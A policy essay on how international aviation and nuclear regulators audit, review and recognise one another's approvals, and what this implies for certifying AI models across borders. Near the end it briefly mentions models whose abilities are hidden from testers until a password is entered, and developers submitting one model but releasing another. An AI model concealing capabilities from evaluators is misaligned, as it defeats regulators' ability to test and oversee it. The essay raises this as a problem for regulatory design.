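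ICAO issued a significant safety concern about Thailand in 2015 because the country's aviation authority had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 that December. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its international airlines. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but this did not oblige the United States to lift its own restriction, and the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

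The FAA's category for a country does not affect whether the agency accepts that country's aircraft designs. Thai airlines mostly fly Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Thailand could regain Category 1 without ever certifying an airliner. The FAA separately assesses a country's ability to certify designs before the United States signs a bilateral agreement with it.

The distinction would matter for AI because a government might be good at supervising how hospitals or banks use a model but have nobody who could test a new one. If countries were certified for AI in a similar way, as some scholars propose, a single rating for both abilities would mislead anyone deciding whether to rely on a country's tests.

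### Peer review by invitation

The IAEA launched its Integrated Regulatory Review Service in 2006 and expected to complete 150 missions by the end of 2024, according to its *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*. It carried out four missions and three follow-ups in 2024 and had more than 21 requests for the next two years, according to its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025).

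The government first invites a mission. It agrees on the scope with the IAEA, and the regulator uses a questionnaire to assess itself against the IAEA's standards. According to the IAEA's *Peer Review Service*, a team of 8 to 20 reviewers led by senior regulators from other countries then visits. The visit to Lithuania in May 2026 lasted 12 days. The team writes a report with *recommendations* where the country falls short of an IAEA requirement and *suggestions* for other improvements. Lithuania's regulator, VATESI, published the team's report in July (*Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*, 2026). A smaller team returns a few years later to check progress.

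Governments choose when to invite a review mission, and some do so late. The IAEA notes that countries planning their first nuclear plant tend to wait until the last phase of preparing for nuclear power, which includes construction. By then, strengthening a weak law or adding staff to an understaffed regulator may delay an expensive project. The agency now offers an additional mission to encourage earlier reviews.

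Follow-up missions partly show how countries act on the advice. In 2023, Belgium's regulator received 17 recommendations, which address departures from IAEA requirements, and 15 suggestions, which are optional improvements. NucNet reports that when the team returned in March 2026, it closed 8 of the recommendations and 14 of the suggestions. A regulator can often carry out a suggestion by itself, while a recommendation may need a new law or more money. The team was still urging the Belgian government to make timely decisions on nuclear policy and funding. In the United States, a 2010 mission made only two recommendations, and the follow-up team in 2014 closed one of them, according to the NRC. Two countries are too few to estimate a general closure rate.

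Reviewers find much the same problems from year to year, including regulators with too little independence, poor planning for future staff and unclear internal procedures. In China, reviewers asked for a documented process for planning inspections and a fuller programme for overseeing safety culture, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An IAEA team can make such recommendations without judging whether any particular reactor is safe.

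### The 2026 review meeting

Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety held their tenth review meeting in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. According to the IAEA, members sent 5,481 written questions about one another's reports beforehand and received answers to 96% of them on time.

Participation was much less complete than that figure suggests. Of the 98 members, 13 submitted no report, 11 did not attend and 33 asked no written questions. The 13 that did not report have no nuclear power plants, so the missing reports did little to weaken scrutiny of existing reactors. The failure of three members to answer the written questions put to them was more serious, because one of them, Bangladesh, is building its first nuclear plant. Iran operates a power reactor but has never joined the convention, so the other members cannot question it.

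At the meeting, members divided into seven groups, each including countries with large nuclear programs, countries with small ones, and countries with no plants. Each group discussed its members' reports and reached its conclusions about each country by consensus. The groups identified 229 good practices and areas of good performance, and 221 challenges and suggestions. Switzerland received credit for good performance in four areas and was given one challenge, the long-term supply of technical experts, according to ENSI (2026).

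Consensus lets a country resist a harsh conclusion about itself, which may help explain why praise slightly outnumbered criticism. The groups also applied different standards. In September 2024 members had adopted 13 changes to the review process, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), and had introduced checklists to make judgements about good performance more consistent. Members reported that groups still differed in their methods and results, so a reader can't rank two regulators by counting their challenges.

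The meeting could not settle who was responsible for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupy. One member reported that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says the occupation prevented Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant effectively and from fully carrying out their duties under the convention.

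Members disagreed about how to report on the plant, and the meeting's president recorded their statements. Countries that jointly own an AI developer could reach a similar impasse if two of them claimed to be its regulator, because a review based on national reports depends on everyone knowing which country must report.

### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

For its own evidence, ICAO took the lowest yearly rate of fatal accidents between 1975 and 1999, applied it to traffic in later years, and compared the result with the number of fatal accidents that occurred. The actual number was lower, and the gap widened as traffic grew.

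Flying became safer after ICAO's audits began, but that doesn't show how much the audits contributed. Airlines also bought better aircraft and warning systems in those years, and ICAO acknowledges that technology and other measures played a part. ICAO has audited nearly every country, so there is no large group of unaudited countries to compare with the rest.

A stronger test would compare countries whose scores rose with countries whose scores did not, allowing for differences in traffic, aircraft, terrain and wealth. Wealth matters because a poor country may have both an understaffed regulator and badly equipped airports, so low scores could accompany more accidents even if weak oversight did not cause them. Fatal accidents are also very rare. ICAO counted ten in 2024 and four in 2025, when there were about 38 million flights. Most countries have none in a given year, so researchers would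 need many years of data, and the scores would change during that time.

Researchers would also have to decide which country's score to test. Indonesia raised its score to about 80% in 2017, and a year later the Lion Air 737 MAX crashed near Jakarta. If researchers go by the airline's country, the accident counts against Indonesia, even though American regulators had approved the faulty software.

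It is even harder to test whether countries that do better in nuclear reviews are safer, because Fukushima is the only severe accident at a nuclear power plant since the IAEA launched its review service.

### Consequences and candour

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) groups ICAO and the IAEA together as bodies that set common standards and help countries apply them consistently. But a country risks far more by failing an ICAO audit than by doing poorly in an IAEA peer review. Its airlines need permission to land abroad, and other governments can withhold that permission with little harm to themselves. Reactors don't cross borders, so a foreign regulator dissatisfied with how a country supervises them usually has nothing to withhold, and that country's government risks mainly its reputation.

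AI is closer to aviation in this respect when a developer sells access to a model over the internet, since a government can restrict that access. But the threat of restriction works best for countries with large markets. The United States could seriously damage a foreign developer's business by excluding its model, while a small country that excluded an American model might hurt its own users more than the developer. Aviation has the same imbalance. Other countries grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, but they did not stop American airlines from opening new routes, even when inquiries later criticised the FAA.

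Defenders of voluntary review argue that regulators admit more when they have less to lose. An official has a reason to say little if an honest answer could keep the national airline from getting new routes. The argument is plausible, and the United States applies the same principle to pilots. NASA runs a confidential system for pilots to report their mistakes, and the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations that they report promptly.

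The evidence from the nuclear reviews is less encouraging. Members called their discussions in Vienna frank, but they were judging themselves, and only 12 had put their reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting. Japan volunteered for its 2007 review, but the reviewers did not discover how close the regulator was to the industry. ICAO depends less on candour because it counts missing evidence as a failure. An AI body could apply ICAO's rule to facts it can check, such as a regulator's legal powers and staff numbers, and let regulators report mistakes and near misses confidentially.

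### What an audit can miss

An auditor can confirm that a regulator has the power to refuse an approval, employs enough engineers and has written procedures for them to follow. None of this proves that the engineers decided correctly about a particular design. For example, the United States had scored well in ICAO's audits long before the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

Airworthiness scores are especially easy to misread because ICAO excludes questions about designing and manufacturing aircraft when it scores countries that do neither. Such a country could score 90% without employing anyone able to judge a new flight-control system. The worldwide airworthiness average of 83% therefore mostly reflects how countries supervise aircraft designed and certificated elsewhere.

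Regulators can also prepare to answer audit questions instead of improving how they oversee safety. ICAO found that authorities supervising air traffic services often write guidance for their inspectors that copies the audit protocol questions without explaining what to check or how. In 2026, it trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish processes that people use from those that exist only on paper, to prepare for new questions about safety management.

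Auditors of an AI testing institute could choose a few past examinations and follow each from the developer's first submission to the final decision. They could ask which tests the institute ran itself, what it did when its results differed from the developer's, and whether it had ever delayed a release. They would still have to repeat some of the tests to find out whether the results were right.

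## Joint reviews, and disputes over recognition

In 2005 the American, French and Finnish nuclear regulators were examining the EPR, a large reactor that the French company Areva hoped to sell in several countries. They began to cooperate on it, and the next year their arrangement became the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP). By 2017 it had 16 national regulators as members, including those of China, Russia and India. Three of the regulators examining the EPR found the same flaw but accepted different repairs.

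### The EPR's control systems

A reactor has control systems, which run the plant in normal conditions, and safety systems, which take over when something goes wrong. A single fault should not be able to disable both. In the EPR, Areva had linked the two closely. It had also split protection of the reactor between Teleperm XS, a computer platform developed for nuclear plants, and SPPA-T2000, an ordinary industrial platform.

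Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety, explained its concerns to Areva and the French electricity company EDF in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009). The companies claimed that Teleperm would fail no more than once in 100,000 times it was needed, and SPPA-T2000 no more than once in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives a one-in-a-billion chance that both fail. HSE thought both figures would be very difficult, if not impossible, to substantiate. The combined chance of failure was 100 times lower than the one claimed for Sizewell B, an existing British plant whose second protection system did not depend on software.

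The multiplication is valid only if the two platforms fail independently. Suppose one in a hundred Teleperm failures came from a fault that also disabled SPPA-T2000. Both would then fail about once in 10 million demands, 100 times as often as claimed, however reliable SPPA-T2000 was by itself. HSE had reason to worry about such faults because the same company had originally developed both platforms and less important systems could send commands to more important ones.

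On 2 November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators said in a joint statement that the EPR's original design did not comply with the principle of independence, and that Areva and its customers had agreed to change it (*Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, 2009, published by the French regulator, ASN). The regulators expected the solutions to be similar but "not necessarily identical". Areva replied that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the EPR, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*.

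The Finnish plant already had a backup that used hardware instead of software. In France, EDF copied some of SPPA-T2000's protective functions onto Teleperm, and ASN accepted this in April 2012 (ASN, 2012). ASN had presented its conclusions to the American, British and Finnish regulators that January, but they said they would continue their own analysis. Almost four years after HSE's letter, Britain settled on a safety system without computers and on one-way data links, according to ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013).

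The three regulators were in contact while they reached their conclusion. Specialists from the MDEP countries had been meeting about the EPR's controls since January 2008. Finland raised the problem in December 2008 and Britain in early 2009, and France questioned the safety of SPPA-T2000 in October 2009. HSE sent its letter to ASN and planned to send it to the other regulators. HSE also argued that if the Finnish plant could have a hardware backup, a British one probably could too. Because of this contact, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been if each had found the problem independently, but each regulator had a better argument against a company that said a change was impractical.

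MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020) reports that the Finnish, French, British and Chinese versions of the EPR differed in their backups, their safety classifications and the way they ranked competing commands, although reviewers had started with the impression that the EPR was a standard product. The differences came from national rules, customers' preferences and designers' choices. MDEP did not rank the solutions, and it warned against assuming that another backup always makes a plant safer, because experience suggests that faults affecting several safety systems at once come mainly from mistakes in maintenance or calibration.

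AI testing bodies could likewise agree that a safeguard fails and leave each country to choose a remedy. Filters around a model can differ between countries, but if the problem lies in the model itself, the developer would have to retrain it for everyone or maintain several versions, much as Areva ended up with several EPRs.

### What MDEP's members shared

MDEP went on to cover six reactor designs. By the end of 2021 its members had published 39 common positions and 43 technical reports, according to its *Phase 1 Summary Report 2006-2021*. They also exchanged draft findings and the questions they were asking manufacturers. Sometimes inspectors from other countries took part when a regulator inspected a supplier under its own rules, then used whatever results applied under their own regulations.

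One common position covers tests that only the first plant of a type needs to perform. It guides companies that want credit for a test already done on a similar reactor elsewhere. A regulator that grants the credit relies on a foreign measurement but still decides for itself whether the plant is safe.

Licensing remained national. The American, British and Chinese regulators shared their assessments of the AP1000, but each still completed its own and found the design acceptable under its own country's rules. MDEP reports that common positions let members avoid some additional assessment, but it does not estimate the time saved.

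The members wrote that favourable account themselves, and regulators with less use for the programme had tended to drop out. Canada and the United States left the group on the EPR's controls when their EPR reviews stopped. Finland left two other groups after a planned reactor was cancelled, and Sweden withdrew from MDEP altogether in 2019. When MDEP reorganised for 2022, it kept only its groups on one Russian and one Chinese design, and the United States and France were not among the countries planning the new framework. Regulators evidently cooperate as long as they have the same product to review.

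The biggest obstacle to taking part was more urgent work at home. Members also had different rules on sharing information, and had to consider export licences and commercial secrets. Regulators needed manufacturers to answer technical questions, but might speak less freely to one another with them present. For AI testers, a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack might also be dangerous to circulate.

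### Sharing the review of small reactors

More recent cooperation has focused on small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build in large numbers from a standard design. Repeating the review in each country would undermine that plan. The table compares the newer arrangements with MDEP.

| Arrangement | What regulators share | What stays national | Time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDEP | Findings, questions, some inspections of suppliers | Every licensing decision | 15 years for the first phase | Some repeated assessment, with no total |
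| Nuward early review | Comments on selected safety topics | The rules applied and any later licence | One year for the pilot; third phase due to end in 2026 | Unknown until companies apply for licences |
| BWRX-300 cooperation | Joint reports on technical topics | Applications, permits and licences | Under agreements dating from 2019 | Meant to reduce duplication, with no total |
| IAEA harmonisation initiative | Methods of cooperation | All reviews and licences | Since 2022 | Too indirect to measure |
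| US-UK partnership | Leadership of parts of a review, and the results | Final decisions | Targets of two years for a design and one for a site | One to two years per project, if it works |

From June 2022 to June 2023, the French, Finnish and Czech regulators jointly reviewed Nuward, a small reactor that a subsidiary of EDF is developing, according to ASN, STUK and SÚJB's *NUWARD SMR Joint Early Review Pilot Phase Closure Report* (2023). Each regulator applied its own country's rules rather than a common list of criteria agreed in advance, and the joint summary recorded individual views as well as shared ones. The regulators found that differences between national rules did not always require a design change, according to World Nuclear News' *More countries set to join Nuward SMR joint early review*.

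Dutch, Polish and Swedish regulators joined for a second phase, whose results appeared in December 2025 (ASNR's *Small modular reactors* (2025)). The phase covered topics including the containment building, electrical systems and the prevention of unintended chain reactions. Belgium and Italy have joined the third phase. Participants report that the work helped countries revising their own rules, which is useful to a government with little recent experience of licensing reactors.

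These reviews do not approve a design. Finland's regulator organised a similar one for the LDR-50, a small Finnish reactor. The authorities reached broadly similar conclusions but did not issue a binding decision or a joint position, according to World Nuclear News' *International safety review of Finnish SMR design completed*. A design may also change after an early review. In 2024 EDF replaced its original plans for Nuward with a design based on more proven technology, which probably made some of the first comments obsolete. AI developers revise their products much faster, so a joint review of an unfinished model would need to focus on methods and safeguards likely to remain in the final version.

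The American and Canadian regulators have gone further with the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. CNSC, the Canadian regulator, says the aims of this work include reducing duplication and using each other's analysis, as far as national law allows. In 2023 staff from both agencies reviewed the company's paper on building the containment and the reactor building from steel plates with concrete between them. They later reviewed a fuller submission on the same subject, and staff at each agency used the results in their own process. A second joint report covered the company's general safety strategy. CNSC found the proposals generally consistent with Canadian regulations but identified areas that needed more development, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

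Canada licensed Ontario Power Generation to build the first BWRX-300, at Darlington near Toronto, in April 2025. The licence did not apply in the United States, so the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public utility, had to apply to the NRC for a construction permit to build the same reactor in Tennessee, which it did in May 2025. Britain joined the cooperation through a three-way agreement in March 2024, but its regulator was already examining the BWRX-300 in its own Generic Design Assessment. The three countries can agree about a steel wall, but each must still decide whether a particular company may build a reactor on a particular site.

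The IAEA's Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative, which began in 2022, develops procedures that any group of regulators could use to exchange information, review designs before licensing, or draw on one another's completed reviews. The IAEA does not use the initiative to approve reactors. ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2025) lists the initiative among the British regulator's main international relationships.

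The nuclear agreement closest to aviation's system is between the United States and Britain. On 15 September 2025 their nuclear regulators signed a revised memorandum alongside a wider government partnership. The memorandum allows one regulator to lead on part of a review and the other to recognise the result once it has checked enough to satisfy its own law, according to Modern Power Systems. Both keep the right to decide independently. The governments expected licensing to take about two years instead of three or four, according to World Nuclear News' *Raft of US-UK nuclear deals ahead of Trump visit*.

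That figure is a forecast. A design review that began on the day of the signing would not reach its two-year deadline until September 2027. The partners are also unusually well matched, because they share a language, have long experience of nuclear regulation and had worked together under a 2020 memorandum. Even if the partnership does save two years, countries with newer regulators may not be able to do the same.

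### ITER and the French regulator

Each of these reactors belongs, or will belong, to an operator under one country's law. ITER, the fusion project, belongs to an international organisation whose members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Such organisations are usually exempt from much of their host country's law, but ITER's founding treaty binds it to French law on nuclear safety and several related subjects. It makes its own rules on other matters, according to the ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations*.

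ITER therefore holds a French nuclear authorisation and answers to the French regulator much as a French power company would. A government decree of November 2012 allowed the organisation to create the installation. A year later ASN set technical requirements, including several *hold points*, at which work must stop until the regulator consents. One comes before assembly of the *tokamak*, the ring-shaped machine in which magnets will confine the hot fuel. Its vacuum vessel consists of nine sectors, each several storeys high, which workers must weld together.

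On 1 February 2021, ITER asked ASN for permission to start assembly, and ASN had a year to decide. A week before the deadline, ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, refused in a letter, *Iter INB no 174* (2022). Several of his reasons were connected. ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the installation's design allowed for, and it had not shown that it could keep radiation doses under control. The heavy shielding was unfinished, and it would rest on a concrete slab that had already separated from some of its earthquake bearings. ITER had not updated its calculations for the changed loads or the damage. The first two vessel sectors also had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welding method might not work.

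ASN told ITER to finish the design and apply again. It recommended a thorough review with outside contributors, and warned ITER against doing anything to the defective sectors that would be hard to reverse.

ITER gave a calmer account. Gilles Perrier, its head of safety and quality, said in *Tokamak assembly hold point* (2022) that hold points were a normal part of licensing and that the refusal had not yet affected the schedule. He described the errors in the sectors as limited and defined the prohibited step narrowly, as welding the first two sectors together, because ITER considered it irreversible. Workers lowered the first sector into the pit that May.

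Events counted against the optimistic reading. In its report on 2022, ASN wrote that inspections had revealed a lack of safety culture in the handling of some manufacturing defects. ITER also found corrosion in cooling equipment on the thermal shields, and in 2023 it lifted the installed sector back out for repair. The refusal did not cause all of the delay that followed, since ITER would have had to repair the parts anyway. But the repairs would probably have been much harder if workers had already welded the sectors together.

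In 2025 ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said that trust with the French regulator had been re-established (Barabaschi, 2025). But ASNR, which replaced ASN as the French regulator that year, inspected the site five times and found that ITER was still not paying enough attention to the effects of its many technical changes. ITER has had difficulty producing a conclusive safety case for the whole life of the project, so it has proposed to prove its safety in stages, using what it learns in one phase of operation to justify the next.

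The hold point remained in force while installation continued. Seven of the nine sectors were in place by late November 2026, and ITER planned to install the other two by mid-2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). Joining the sectors still requires the regulator's authorisation, for which ITER planned to apply in 2026. Each sector installed makes another refusal more expensive, although ITER showed in 2023 that it can remove one.

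The French regulator, ASNR, stayed in charge even after ITER's vessel was exempted from pressure-equipment rules in 2026. The ITER Organization says the vessel is still a component that matters for safety under French nuclear law. ASNR (2026) gave ITER 12 months to list the safety requirements that apply to the vessel.

ITER is the closest precedent for putting an internationally owned AI developer under one national regulator. A French agency withheld permission for a key assembly step in a project paid for by governments representing more than half the world's population, and none of them overruled it. They had accepted the agency's authority in the founding treaty, before anyone knew which of its decisions would be unwelcome. A founding treaty for AI could likewise require the host regulator's consent before any irreversible step, such as publishing a model for download. ITER is not a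 precedent for recognition abroad, however, because the machine stays in France and no other member has to decide whether to admit it. Every country would have to make that decision about an AI model.

### Canada and the Gulfstream jets

Aviation authorities regularly validate each other's certificates with little attention outside the trade press, so the disputes that become widely known are mostly those in which politicians have intervened. On 29 January 2026 President Trump wrote that Canada had "wrongfully, illegally, and steadfastly refused" to certify four American business jets, the Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800. According to CFJC Today's *Trump threatens tariffs, decertification on Canadian-made aircraft* (2026), he announced that the United States was "decertifying" all Canadian-made aircraft until Canada approved the Gulfstreams, and threatened a 50% tariff.

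The main target was Bombardier, a Canadian competitor of Gulfstream. American owners had 150 of its Global Express jets and 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft of all types in service, according to *Trump says US decertifying Bombardier Global Express until Canada certifies Gulfstream* (2026), a Reuters story. Grounding them would have hurt American airlines and companies immediately. A White House official later said the threat applied only to future deliveries, according to Travel Tomorrow. It was unclear how the president could carry out the threat, because withdrawing a certificate is the FAA's job.

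The American complaint had some basis, since the FAA had certified the G500 in 2018 and both the FAA and EASA had certified the G800 in April 2025. But Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said that the requests for certification were "absolutely recent" and that the work was well under way (Bloomberg's *Canada Says Jet Approval Trump Complained About Is Underway*, 2026). If Gulfstream had applied to Canada years after its American approval, the time since that approval is a poor measure of how slow Canada was. The transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, said he did not interfere in certification, though he had been in touch with the manufacturers (Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat*, 2026).

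Canada certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February (Bloomberg's *Canada Approves Some Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats*, 2026) and the other two on 23 February, less than four weeks after the threat (Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats*, 2026). The timing suggests that the pressure worked, at least by moving Gulfstream up the queue, but it does not show that Canadian engineers ignored a safety problem. They may have been close to finishing, or have settled the remaining questions by imposing conditions or letting Gulfstream supply proof later.

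Trump tied the American threat to approval of another company's products, not to a defect in Bombardier's. John Gradek, an aviation expert at McGill University, defended Canada's right to review aircraft on their merits. Validation depends on that right, because a review cannot stop an unsafe product if the importing country must approve the design by a date its trading partner chooses.

A government could use AI approvals in the same way, threatening to exclude another country's models until that country admits its own. A recognition agreement could make this harder by allowing suspension only for a stated safety reason and by excluding tariffs from its scope. It could also specify that review time runs from the date the developer submits a complete application, so that both sides would at least agree on how long the review had taken.

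### The C919 in Europe

China's aviation authority certified the C919, a competitor to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, in September 2022, but Europe's regulator, EASA, has still not approved it. The manufacturer, COMAC, sought European approval in 2019, but the pandemic interrupted the work. COMAC restarted its application in November 2023 and asked EASA to finish by 2026, according to Fortune (2024). Luc Tytgat, then EASA's acting head, said the aircraft was "too new for us to know how easy or difficult it will be".

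In April 2025 his successor, Florian Guillermet, forecast that European approval would take three to six years. Aviación al Día (2025) reported that EASA still had to test the design and some components and carry out flight trials. Guillermet praised COMAC's commitment and said he had no doubt it would succeed. On his forecast, European approval would come between 2028 and 2031, about six to nine years after China's. By contrast, the FAA and EASA approved the Gulfstream G800 in the same month.

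An agreement between the EU and China has provided a legal basis for EASA's work on certifying the C919 since 2020, according to AvioRadar's *EASA certification for China's C919 still 3-6 years away*. But EASA has much less experience relying on Chinese findings about a large airliner than on American ones, and it has become more cautious about American findings since the 737 MAX. EASA pilots flew the C919 near Shanghai in late 2025, and further flights in January 2026 were part of the third of four phases, according to Aviation A2Z's *EASA pilots flies C919 for certification test* (2026). The last phase is a complete review of compliance, in which EASA must close any open findings.

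COMAC had hoped for approval of the C919 as early as 2025, according to Air Data News' *EASA steps up C919 certification campaign, report says*. The technical explanation for the delay is more convincing than a desire to protect Airbus, which does not explain why EASA stepped up its testing in 2026. Guillermet's forecast was also not unusual, since certifying a new airliner commonly takes five to eight years. Still, a Chinese official could reasonably point out that every year of delay protects Airbus from a competitor in its home market, and outsiders can't rule out that trade has affected how many people EASA assigned to the work.

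EASA could reduce the suspicion by publishing which tests and findings remain open, if COMAC agreed to disclose them. A country that declined to rely on a foreign AI test could likewise publish which result it doubted and what further evidence would satisfy it. The developer would then know what to fix, and other governments could judge whether the objection was about safety.

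## What scholars have proposed for AI

No government has tried any of the complete schemes that scholars have designed for approving advanced AI across borders. Scholars base each scheme on an existing institution that governs aircraft, drugs or nuclear material. Two proposals borrow in detail from different parts of aviation regulation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would judge countries' regulators and leave the approval of models to them. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes an American regulator that would approve models one at a time, much as the FAA approves aircraft designs.

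| Job | Trager and colleagues | *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standards | The international organisation, with national regulators and companies | The American regulator |
| Examine the model | The developer or outside testers, under the home country's regulator | The developer runs the tests, and the regulator repeats a sample |
| Issue the approval | The home country's regulator | The American regulator |
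| Permit use in a country | The home regulator controls access; other countries refuse AI from uncertified countries | The American regulator, for its own market |
| Monitor and withdraw | The home regulator, which the international organisation checks | The American regulator |

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and regulators. It would certify countries, rather than companies or models, after checking that their laws contain the standards and their regulators can enforce them.

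Under this proposal, national regulators would license frontier models, the companies that train them, and the operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training a model, a developer would have to tell its regulator what data and hardware it meant to use. The developer or an outside tester would assess the risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model.

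The proposal gives 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training as an example of a threshold for requiring a licence. A year later, *Certified Safe* used 10²⁶, following an executive order by President Biden, and noted that no known model had yet reached it. Some models have since exceeded it. Both proposals treat the figure as adjustable, which seems wise, since two sensible choices made a year apart differ by a factor of a hundred.

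Members would enforce the standards by refusing AI products from uncertified countries, along with other goods whose supply chains include such AI. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. The IAIO could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an offender would risk losing its own certificate. Punishment would then be the default unless governments coordinated to avoid it, whereas most treaties depend on governments being willing to punish offenders. Trager and colleagues admit that this version is fragile, because if one large market left, others might follow and the agreement might not survive.

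They support the trade penalties with a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties fail to have their intended effects, the main exceptions being treaties about trade and finance. This does not show that trade penalties would make an AI safety treaty work, although the study found that enforcement provisions were the one design feature likely to help treaties outside trade and finance.

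The scheme resembles ICAO's audits more than type certification. A type certificate covers one design, and a second authority can use the work behind it, whereas an IAIO certificate would record a finding about a government's laws, staff and ability to enforce. Like ICAO, the organisation could not punish anyone. Members would act on its findings through their own rules, as the United States does when it puts a country in Category 2. Trager and colleagues describe that American sanction as a power to keep the country's airlines out, but it stops only new services, so a full ban on AI from uncertified countries would be harsher.

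A competent regulator can still approve an unsafe product, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. A Brazilian official could learn from an IAIO certificate that the American regulator was sound, but not what that regulator had found about a particular model, so Brazil would still need something like validation. Trager and colleagues mention a body that comes closer to providing this, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment. It has testing bodies review one another and tells participating countries not to repeat tests. Their list of the IAIO's elements includes no rule against repeating tests.

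The import ban would also be hard to apply. A German carmaker might use a foreign model to write braking software, and nothing in the finished car would reveal it. Timber certifiers solve a similar problem by tracking wood through a chain of approved owners, but someone would have to build such a chain for code. The proposal concedes that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to evolve.

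Under the proposal, international staff would not usually examine the models themselves, because they would learn how the leading companies train them. Rival governments might then get that information from the staff, as some are believed to have done with nuclear technology through the IAEA. Countries with leading developers would therefore examine their own developers' models, while a country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly. Oddly, this means international examiners might look closely at a small developer in a small country but never at the American and Chinese companies with the most dangerous models.

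### Certifying one model

*Certified Safe* proposes a Federal AI Administration within the US Department of Energy. A developer planning, for example, a model that will use websites on its customers' behalf would begin with informal talks with the regulator and report how much computing power it will use in training. If that amount is below a set threshold, the process would normally end there, although the regulator could still review a smaller model with an unusual design.

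Above the threshold, the developer needs a *training authorisation*. To apply, the developer describes the model and the training data, sets out a schedule, and predicts what the model will be able to do at fixed points during training. It also lists safety precautions and shows that the data centre is secure enough for a model of that ability. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this before training can start. This is stricter than aviation, where manufacturers can build a prototype long before they have a type certificate. Approval comes before training because a spy could steal a trained model by copying its file, even if the developer never releases it.

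Training takes months, during which the developer saves and tests intermediate versions of the model. If one performs outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its forecasts, and the regulator can demand tighter security or order a pause. Meanwhile, the developer and regulator write the *certification basis* for the model's release, and the developer drafts a plan for testing the model against each requirement.

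The FAA's requirements can be very precise. For example, emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. An AI requirement might similarly set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a named test. Unusual features would call for special conditions, as they do in aviation, where the Airbus A380 had 32. For example, a model that uses websites might have to obey the files site owners use to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone.

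After training, the developer runs the tests and argues that the results satisfy each requirement. The regulator makes the *compliance findings*. It has full access to the model's internal workings and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the developer which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release to which that requirement does not apply.

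A developer whose model is certified receives instructions for keeping the model safe and a *model deployment card*, which lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal. The developer and the regulator retest the model periodically with the latest techniques for drawing out hidden abilities. The developer reports harmful incidents. The regulator inspects the developer's sites and can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

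This is a domestic American scheme, and it leaves open what another country should do with the certificate. The paperwork would suit a validating authority, which could learn from the certification basis what the Americans had required, from the test plan how they had checked it, and from the deployment card under what conditions they had allowed release. The secret tests would be harder to share, because each additional government that had them would make a leak to developers more likely. A foreign regulator that first heard of the model after training would also be too late for its own requirements to influence the design.

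*Certified Safe* chose the FAA as its main model partly because, by the paper's count, American commercial aviation had only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the 346 people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes abroad. Those deaths should matter at least as much to a foreign government deciding whether to rely on an American certificate.

Approvals would be even harder to share between countries under another American proposal for vetting models before release. *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get a new model first. Decisions to block or release a model would be temporary and reversible as far as possible. The examiners would consult intelligence agencies, because classified information may affect whether a model is safe to release.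 That is sensible for the United States, but it might be able to give an ally only some of its reasons for approving a model.

### Five deep problems

*Certified Safe* grades a dozen obstacles to the scheme it proposes and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval would need much more work before it could succeed.

The first concerns cheating. A developer could submit one model and release another, or use an uncertified model inside the company. Researchers had already shown that a model's abilities can be hidden from testers until someone enters a password. The proposal relies partly on whistle-blowers to expose cheating, and cites Volkswagen, which had fitted 11 million cars with devices that reduced emissions only during tests. Regulators learned of the devices in 2015, when an employee disobeyed instructions and told them.

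Two more of the deep problems concern the certification basis. Nobody knows how to write a list of requirements complete enough that any model meeting it would be safe, and many of the tests needed to show compliance are unreliable or do not exist. Moving the work to an international body would solve neither problem and might hide them, because if all countries used the same incomplete list, there would be no disagreements between them to reveal its gaps.

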